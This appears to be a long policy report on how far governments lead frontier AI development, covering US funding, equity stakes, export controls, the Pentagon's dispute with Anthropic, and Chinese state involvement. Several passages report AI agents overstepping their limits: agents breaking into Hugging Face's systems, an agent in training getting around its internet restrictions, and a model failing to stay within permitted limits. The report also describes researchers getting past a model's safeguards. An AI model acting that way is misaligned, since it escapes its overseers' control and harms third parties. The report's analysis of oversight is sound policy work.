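An executive order lets a president start quickly because it directs agencies to use powers they already have. Only Congress can provide money, however, and this order makes the work depend on available funds. In July 2025, Congress had voted $150 million for AI models at the department. The department announced about $320 million of investments in December, including a shared computing service for scientific data and models, and offered another $293 million in research grants in March 2026. These two announcements total about $613 million, which is about 2% of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money.

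The department has made a larger commitment to computers, though it announced the most important ones a month before Trump signed the order. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is to get Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a smaller machine called Equinox, with 10,000. Oak Ridge is to get two machines, Lux and Discovery, through a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD and others. Companies supply part of the capital for the Oak Ridge machines and will share the computing power with the government.

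If one Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100s, Solstice will have the computing power of roughly 250,000 H100s. This is nearly six times as much as El Capitan has, but about a quarter of the average for Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Abilene site. Solstice will be large enough for serious AI research but too small to match the leading companies.

In December 2025, 24 organisations signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Such memorandums state an intention to cooperate but do not oblige a company to build anything. Google offered all 17 of the department's national laboratories access to its "AI co-scientist", a system that proposes hypotheses and research plans. Earlier that year, OpenAI had agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

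The mission's early results were mostly organisational. In its first four months the department signed the memorandums, invited applications for grants and published a list of 26 scientific and technical challenges in areas such as fusion power, nuclear energy and critical minerals. None of the challenges is to build AGI. The order's main technical deadline was also modest, since the department only had to show an early version of the platform working on at least one challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026.

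Trump's order describes the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison has some historical basis, because Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne all grew out of the bomb project, and companies are again working beside government scientists. In other respects it is weak. The Manhattan Project had one product, one customer and, in the end, practically unlimited funding, whereas the Genesis Mission has 26 challenges and depends on Congress for its funding each year. Even if the department spent the whole $613 million in one year, that would be about 0.002% of US GDP, one two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

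DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative is a better comparison, because it also spread a modest budget over many uses of AI. The Energy Department has avoided one of DARPA's difficulties because it can start from general models that already work and that companies keep improving. As a result, the laboratories depend on those companies for the most capable models.

By the two-part test, the government leads the development of some models within the mission. When a national laboratory trains its own model to predict the properties of new materials, the government leads the project because it decides when training starts and owns the result, but it does not lead when the laboratory uses a model from OpenAI or Google. The models whose development it leads are specialised scientific tools. A laboratory with Solstice could attempt a more general model if the department decided to, although it would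 also need researchers who know how to train one.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It received 433.3 million shares at about $20.50 each, and paid with grants and other support that it had awarded to Intel but not yet handed over.

Intel's filing described the government's stake as passive, with no board seat and no special governance or information rights, as Hindustan Times reports in *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It became Intel's largest single shareholder, but on paper it has less influence than an ordinary investor with a stake that size, who could vote against management or campaign for a board seat.

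The government appears to have put pressure on Intel to get its shares. Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before he announced the deal. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board papers from an unsealed shareholder lawsuit. According to these papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against "thinking that this is a negotiation", and the finance chief was advised that refusing would have consequences. The full notes of the board's meetings are still sealed, so the directors' views are only partly known.

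If the papers are accurate, the government could put heavy pressure on Intel before it owned any shares, because it controlled grants that Intel was counting on. So the size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to its influence there. But the deal is weak evidence of who directs AI development, because Intel makes chips and does not train frontier models.

The second Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies by late 2026, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government has committed about $10 billion for these stakes, most of it for Intel. Congress did not vote on the purchases. Earlier administrations also bought stakes in private companies, but mostly during wars or crises and with congressional approval, as in the 2008 bank rescues.

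One of the 41, the US Steel stake, differs from the Intel stake because it is a "golden share", which lets the government veto some of the company's decisions, such as moving its headquarters. A golden share in a frontier company could give the government a veto over training runs, which would meet the control condition without the government buying ordinary shares. No such deal exists for an AI developer, but the US Steel arrangement shows that the terms of a stake matter more than its percentage.

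### Money from chip sales to China

The government also takes a share of some chip sales to China, though it owns no stake in the sellers. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold there in return for export licences. That December Trump said the share for a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, would be 25%. In January 2026 he set a 25% tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way to foreign buyers. Taxing the chips as imports avoids a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Mint estimates the government's share at 15–20%, which looks too low for chips subject to the tariff.

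These payments give the government revenue and a financial interest in Nvidia's sales to China. Its licences also let it decide which Chinese customers may buy the chips. But the government gets no say over what Nvidia's American customers train, so the arrangement meets neither condition of the test.

### Proposed stakes in OpenAI and Nvidia

Press reports often discuss the Intel deal alongside ideas that have only been raised in talks or interviews. The table shows the status of each in early December 2026.

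| Company | Stake or idea | State |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9%, with no board seat | Agreed in August 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5%, possibly for a public fund | Reported proposal, with no announced deal |
| Anthropic | A stake of unknown size | Anthropic and the administration deny discussing one |
| Nvidia | A stake of unknown size | Trump's remarks, not yet raised with Nvidia |

The idea of a government stake in OpenAI came partly from the company. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a June CNBC report that White House officials had discussed the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. Under the proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which could pay dividends to American households. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a July Financial Times report that Altman wanted every leading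 AI company to give the government a 5% stake.

A 5% stake would not let the government run OpenAI. Microsoft has held about 27% since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and it does not run the company because a non-profit foundation appoints the board. Altman's plan is mainly a way to share profits with the public, though a company might also hope that a government with a stake in its success would treat it well. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in June, proposing that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A stake that large, with ordinary votes and board seats, could give the government control over when a company trains its models.

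In an interview that TIME published on 1 October 2026, Trump said he would not nationalise the leading AI companies. Asked why the government had not taken shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan (2026) in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He announced no plan to take shares.

Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, which helps explain why he likes such deals. The stake was worth $36 billion in April, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. A gain of $60 billion would require a share price of about $159, almost eight times what the government paid per share.

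Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee between companies, and cannot be one if it owns part of a company. In AI, that conflict of interest could affect safety as well as competition. A government with a large holding in OpenAI would lose money if it delayed one of the company's models, so it might be less willing to do so.

The discussion of a US stake in Nvidia followed the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November 2026. He resigned after admitting to an affair with a Chinese technology executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump intervened on his behalf and US officials gave assurances about security, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. CBS News reports that Trump said on CNBC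 that day that he would gladly have bought into Nvidia but worried about the law, including possible accusations of insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late".

On 1 December the news site Semafor reported that White House officials wanted people to take these remarks seriously, but that Trump had not raised the idea with Nvidia. Two days later, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, Huang told a Senate committee that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for his reinstatement. At that point there was no offer, price or timetable.

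A deal with Nvidia would be harder to arrange than the one with Intel. The government could convert billions of dollars in unpaid support into Intel shares, but it has given Nvidia no comparable funding. Nvidia is worth trillions of dollars, so a 10% stake would cost hundreds of billions at the market price, many times what the government has committed to all its other stakes combined. Trump would have to persuade Congress to pay, or press Nvidia to give up the shares for little or nothing. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and are likely to investigate the stakes the government already holds. Trump also owns tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, which would make any deal look like a conflict of interest, although the White House says outside managers handle his investments.

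Even if Trump obtained the stake, the government would own part of a supplier to AI developers, not part of a developer. The stake could still matter if it gave the government influence over which customers receive scarce chips first, since developers need chips to train larger models. A passive stake like the one in Intel would not provide that influence.

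## United States government power over training and release

The contracts and share purchases of 2025 and 2026 gave US officials no power to tell a company when to start or stop training. Officials can pressure a frontier company in other ways, from requests it may refuse to orders it must obey, and in 2026 they used most of them. So far they have used them on finished models and military contracts. No official is publicly known to have ordered a company to start or stop a training run.

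The table lists these means roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Means | Legal basis | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The company's consent | A new model close to release | Tests of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 |
| White House Accord | None, since it is a signed promise | Training or deploying a frontier model | Six companies signed in September 2026 |
| Investigation | Consumer protection and other laws | A suspected violation | Inquiry into several AI companies in 2026 |
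| Exclusion from military work | Procurement law | The Pentagon declares a "supply chain risk" | Anthropic, from February 2026 |
| Export controls | Probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Foreign access that officials think dangerous | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Compulsion | Defense Production Act of 1950 | A need of national defence | Reporting duties from 2023, and a proposal against Anthropic in 2026 |

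### Voluntary testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests new models before their developers release them. Its staff look mainly for abilities that would help someone launch a cyberattack or make biological or chemical weapons. The Biden administration set up this process to match the AI safety institutes of Britain and the European Union, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The process depends on agreements with the major developers, so a company could decline a test or release a model that had done badly in one.

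President Trump added to these arrangements with an executive order on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Under the signed order, the NSA runs classified benchmarks for the most capable models, and officials had until 1 August to design a framework for early access. A developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and may give the government access to it up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order does not require anyone to apply for a licence.

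Thirty days is enough time for officials to find a problem and ask the company to wait. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials made such a request in June, when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied, although no published order required it to.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump wants federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord therefore does not commit Amazon or Microsoft, which rent compute to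 Anthropic and OpenAI.

The document is one page long. Each company promises four things:

- controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

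The Accord is the only one of the six means that deals directly with how companies supervise training, but it gives the government no part in that supervision. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method of testing. The auditor's reports go to the company's own board, which would decide what to do if a model were found to have become dangerous halfway through training.

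Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now, the signatories have set their own deadlines. After company leaders met officials again around the start of December, the White House said that the companies would have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year and wanted independent oversight to begin by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

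### Investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which lets it demand documents and testimony from companies it investigates. At the end of September, an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Accord could make the FTC's work easier, because a company that advertised its outside audits and then skipped them might be deceiving its customers.

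The FTC has used this law against finished models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. That remedy came long after the training, and such inquiries often take years. A frontier company may release several generations of models in that time.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI, and prosecutors must notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges if it asks them to. The founding memorandum, which the law firm Bracewell describes in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), is mostly about foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse American AI. It also directs the task force to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome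 regulation". This suggests that the department wants to protect the frontier companies at least as much as restrain them.

Members of Congress can also investigate AI companies. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Senate committee can call executives to testify and embarrass them in public, but it cannot order a company to stop training a model.

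### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over a contract. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses of Claude that it considered unsafe: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use any technology it acquired for any lawful purpose. It would not let a private supplier decide which military operations were acceptable.

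After the talks failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, that previous administrations had reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors and suppliers would have to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). That threatened far more of Anthropic's business than its Pentagon contract, because many large American companies do some work for the military.

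Anthropic filed two lawsuits in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the company's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government in public, and had given it no chance to respond first. The Pentagon's memorandum had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason to raise the company's risk level. The government also argued that Anthropic might keep hidden access to Claude after installing it on military systems. Lin found that the company had no such access, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

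Lin also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a risk, he had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology, and officials later continued to discuss using its Mythos model for sensitive work.

The second case, in Washington, concerned a different rule the Pentagon also used to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 25 September the federal appeals court there upheld the label by two votes to one. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block tasks the military needed. The test under this rule was "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label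 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings stand for now. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the rule in its own case could apply even if Anthropic had no bad motive. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their military work. The appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government, which signed a new purchasing agreement with the company in October. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering a further appeal.

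This outcome confirms that the government can refuse to buy a model. Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. But after months of heavy pressure, Anthropic had not accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the government had no say over what the company trained next. The appeals court's reasoning may still affect training indirectly, because a company that wants military contracts now has a reason to build a version of its model that refuses fewer requests.

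### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government took its most forceful action against a frontier company in June 2026, and the target was again Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, as the company wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

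The government's order did not apply to American users, but it led Anthropic to switch off both models for everybody because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government has never published the order or its legal basis. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) concludes that the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act, because the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly issued the order. The act lets his department inform a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies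 about particular customers in China, but it had never applied one so broadly, to every foreigner in the world.

Researchers at Amazon had set off the episode by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that all the models it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in making the problem look small, but it named the models, so the government could check the claim. Press reports also mention a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos 5 by this route. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* warns that this explanation comes from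 anonymous sources.

In return for the release of its models, Anthropic had to train a new filter, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also had to promise to look for security risks and report them, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

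This makes the voluntary arrangements look less voluntary. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Trump had signed his order on voluntary access only ten days before the suspension, but neither prevented it. Since 30 June, some of Anthropic's cooperation has been a condition of selling its best models. Other developers could see what had happened, which may help explain why OpenAI was willing to wait for approval of GPT-5.6.

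Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to the government's process. It has long argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is clearly set out in law and based on technical facts. Just Security similarly argues that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may be limited to secret orders to one company at a time.

An export control restricts access to a model, so Anthropic could keep training other models during the suspension. But a similar order could interfere with training if it covered a model still under development. Many leading researchers at American companies come from abroad, and a company would struggle to finish a model if those without US citizenship or residence could not access it. No court has ruled on whether the act allows this, because Anthropic settled with the government instead of suing.

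### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's proposal to force Anthropic to supply its technology relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The act lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. In 2020 Trump used it to have General Motors make ventilators for Covid-19 patients.

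In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden used a milder part of the act, its power to collect information, on AI developers. The order required them to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model above a very high threshold of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. This was the closest the government has come to supervising training runs. The reporting rule would have given it early notice of a large run, but no power to halt one. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

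Hegseth's plan would have gone much further, and it is not clear that it would have worked. The government would have had a fairly simple case for demanding faster delivery of the Claude that Anthropic already sold, but it wanted a Claude without the two restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject such an order if it is for something the company does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product. A demand for an AGI system that nobody had yet built would have faced the same objection.

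If the courts accepted such an order, the resulting project could meet both of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's conditions. The government could order a new model, set the start date, and receive a copy to use as it liked. The act also lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities, so he might try to stop a training run by assigning its chips to someone else. No president has tried either with AI.

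### Who stopped training at OpenAI

The clearest evidence of who can stop a training run comes from OpenAI, which interrupted its own work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

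On 20 September an agent in a later training run got around the limits on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

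A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI made all these decisions itself. It chose which work to stop and said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards, without mentioning official permission. On 26 September, during the pause, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", but OpenAI could ignore this because no law obliges a company to continue training. In August Anthropic had also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks on its own initiative.

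Officials may have pressed OpenAI in private. The company was facing inquiries by the FTC and a senator, and its agents had intruded on the government's own websites. But OpenAI had an advantage over officials because it could watch its agents as they trained, while CAISI usually sees a model when it is close to release. Even with full legal authority to stop training, the government would have needed its own staff inside OpenAI, or prompt and honest reports from the company, to act as soon as OpenAI did.

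OpenAI's decision to pause did not bind Google or xAI, so OpenAI risked falling behind while it waited. Only a government could order every American developer to stop at the same time, and the US government has no clear legal authority to do that.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, five days after he signed the Accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate federal AI policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who became Director of National Intelligence in August and oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Trump also named as leaders Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated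 Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), published in Fortune.

The "Super Intelligence Force", headed by an intelligence chief, has much more ordinary tasks than a Manhattan Project. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* summarises its charter, which the Wall Street Journal had seen. The Force is to review the risks of AI and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under the powers that agencies already have. It has 120 days to write a report on these risks, AI's opportunities and what the federal government should do. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) says that the Force will not be a research laboratory. No published account describes it as having authority over any company's training.

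The Force could still make the existing powers more effective. Ferguson's agency can investigate the companies, and Michael's department can stop buying from them. If both act on one plan, a company will find it harder to resist one part of the government while doing business with another. The Justice Department's task force is to be the department's main contact with the Force, which would bring in prosecutors as well. But Clayton's remarks suggest he worries more about losing than about going too fast. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

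If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, just after the companies' deadline for independent oversight under the Accord. The meeting with company leaders around the start of December about carrying out the Accord produced deadlines but no new legal duties.

As far as is publicly known, Congress had not by then given any agency the power to license training or block a release. The Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, may try to do so in 2027. Trump would probably veto a law that slowed development, and they would then need two thirds of both houses to override the veto.

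## State involvement in China, Europe and the Gulf

The United States has the richest technology companies, and its recent governments have preferred to leave commercial work to them, so private leadership in AI could be specific to that country. China is the most important other case because its government has much more power over companies and has had a national AI plan since 2017, but companies build its strongest models too. The governments of a few smaller countries have paid for their own general-purpose models, which we can compare with companies' models.

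### How the Chinese state acts

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, and DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), followed within two weeks. The plan's goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its interim targets were mostly about sales. According to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*, the core AI industry was to reach an output of 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025.

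George Washington University's *China AI Strategy* lists four basic principles of China's AI plan. One was that the market should dominate, with the government providing planning, regulation and support. Another, which sounds more like a crash programme, was to use the socialist system to concentrate resources on major AI projects. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The science ministry then gave national roles to companies that were already strong, including Baidu for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging.

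The state also invests through public funds. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) counts the AI investments of three of them:

| Fund | State backer | Size | AI investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Internet Investment Fund | Internet regulator and finance ministry | 100 billion yuan planned, 30.1 billion paid in | at least 36 |
| China Mobile's industry fund | State-owned telephone company | 26 billion yuan | about 43 |
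| National AI Industry Investment Fund | Industry and finance ministries | 60.06 billion yuan | about 16 |

China's national AI fund is allowed to invest only in AI, but it has been slow to spend its money. In its first 21 months it made visible investments of about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of its 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion). The real figure could be higher, because the fund doesn't publish a list of its holdings. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest as much as the whole fund every four or five days.

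State investors have become much more common in Chinese AI deals. JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026) cites figures from the data company PitchBook showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten such deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025. A small stake can carry special rights. In 2021 a firm partly owned by the China Internet Investment Fund took 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received a seat on the subsidiary's board.

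China also has state laboratories. In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and was then among the largest neural networks. Some of the researchers who worked on it became leading figures at private companies, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023. As in the West, state-funded researchers were prominent early on, and companies took the lead once the work became more expensive.

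Public support for computing in China comes largely from local governments. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan in 2025 for vouchers that cover part of what companies pay to rent computing power, and several provinces have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips.

The central government wants companies to depend less on Nvidia, even if this slows them down. President Trump said in 2026 that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted them to develop their own, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Chinese chipmakers now have 41% of the domestic AI chip market, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips.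 The attempt failed, and DeepSeek went back to using Nvidia's chips for training. This may be the closest officials are known to have come to directing the training of a leading Chinese model, and they appear to have influenced the choice of chips rather than the decision to train.

The government has firmer control over release. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has usually had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard requires the company to test the model on at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, many of them political. These rules don't apply to a model that a company trains and uses only for its own research.

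### Limits on travel and foreign takeovers

In 2026 China's government began to treat AI researchers at private companies as a national asset. Leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country as well as their rank. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, as 정 (2026) reports in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. Both reports rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the limits affect.

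The government has also stopped a foreign company from buying an AI start-up founded in China. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion, and soon began to build the technology into its products. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the two companies to undo the deal, as Liu (2026) reports in *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*.

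IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains that Manus still had developers in Beijing and Wuhan, and that Chinese officials treat technology created in China as domestic wherever its owner is registered. Officials had already barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The British government, by contrast, had let Google buy DeepMind in 2014.

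These measures prevent people and technology from leaving China, but they don't put the state in charge of the companies. They may even weaken the companies. The Straits Times warns that ambitious engineers could respond by going abroad earlier in their careers.

### Who owns China's strongest models

The developers of China's best-known models have different owners, but none is a state laboratory.

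| Company | Main owners and private funders | Known state involvement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL | National AI fund holds about 0.28%; state-backed investors joined a later round |
| Alibaba | Shareholders on the New York and Hong Kong stock exchanges | State-linked investor holds 1% of a media subsidiary |
| Moonshot | Its founders, Alibaba and other investors | National AI fund led a round of more than $3.5 billion |
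| Zhipu | Its founders, from Tsinghua University, and shareholders in Hong Kong | Funds from cities including Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu |
| Xiaomi | Shareholders in Hong Kong, with founder Lei Jun in control | No large known stake |

DeepSeek shows how a state investor can invest in a company without taking it over. Until 2026, DeepSeek relied on money from Liang's hedge fund. Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada* (2026) reported in May that Liang controlled 89.5% of the company and that the state's main chip fund might lead its first outside funding round. Exame suggested that DeepSeek could become a state project.

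The state's part in the final deal turned out to be small. The chip fund did not invest directly, but the national AI fund, which gets nearly all its money from the chip fund, did. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that the company registry then showed the AI fund with about 0.28% of DeepSeek and a partnership of outside investors with 8.52%. According to Sina, the state paid about 980 million yuan, or 2% of a round that raised more than 50 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion.

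Most investors in DeepSeek had to join a partnership managed by its founder, Liang, and received no votes. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the state fund was the only exception. The fund's stake is too small to outvote Liang, but its special treatment suggests that the state wanted more than a profit. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors he was pursuing AGI.

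DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) more in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Liang still decides when DeepSeek trains a model, unless these investors received enough votes to overrule him. The two rounds together raised about $22 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

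On Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test, China's leading models do better on the acquisition condition than on the control condition. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its models, so the Chinese government, like any other government, can run its own copies. There is no public evidence that officials decide when DeepSeek or its rivals start and stop training. They could probably stop a training run, since a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse. But the control condition requires more than the ability to intervene, because otherwise every company in a powerful state would count as a government project.

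### How far Chinese models trail

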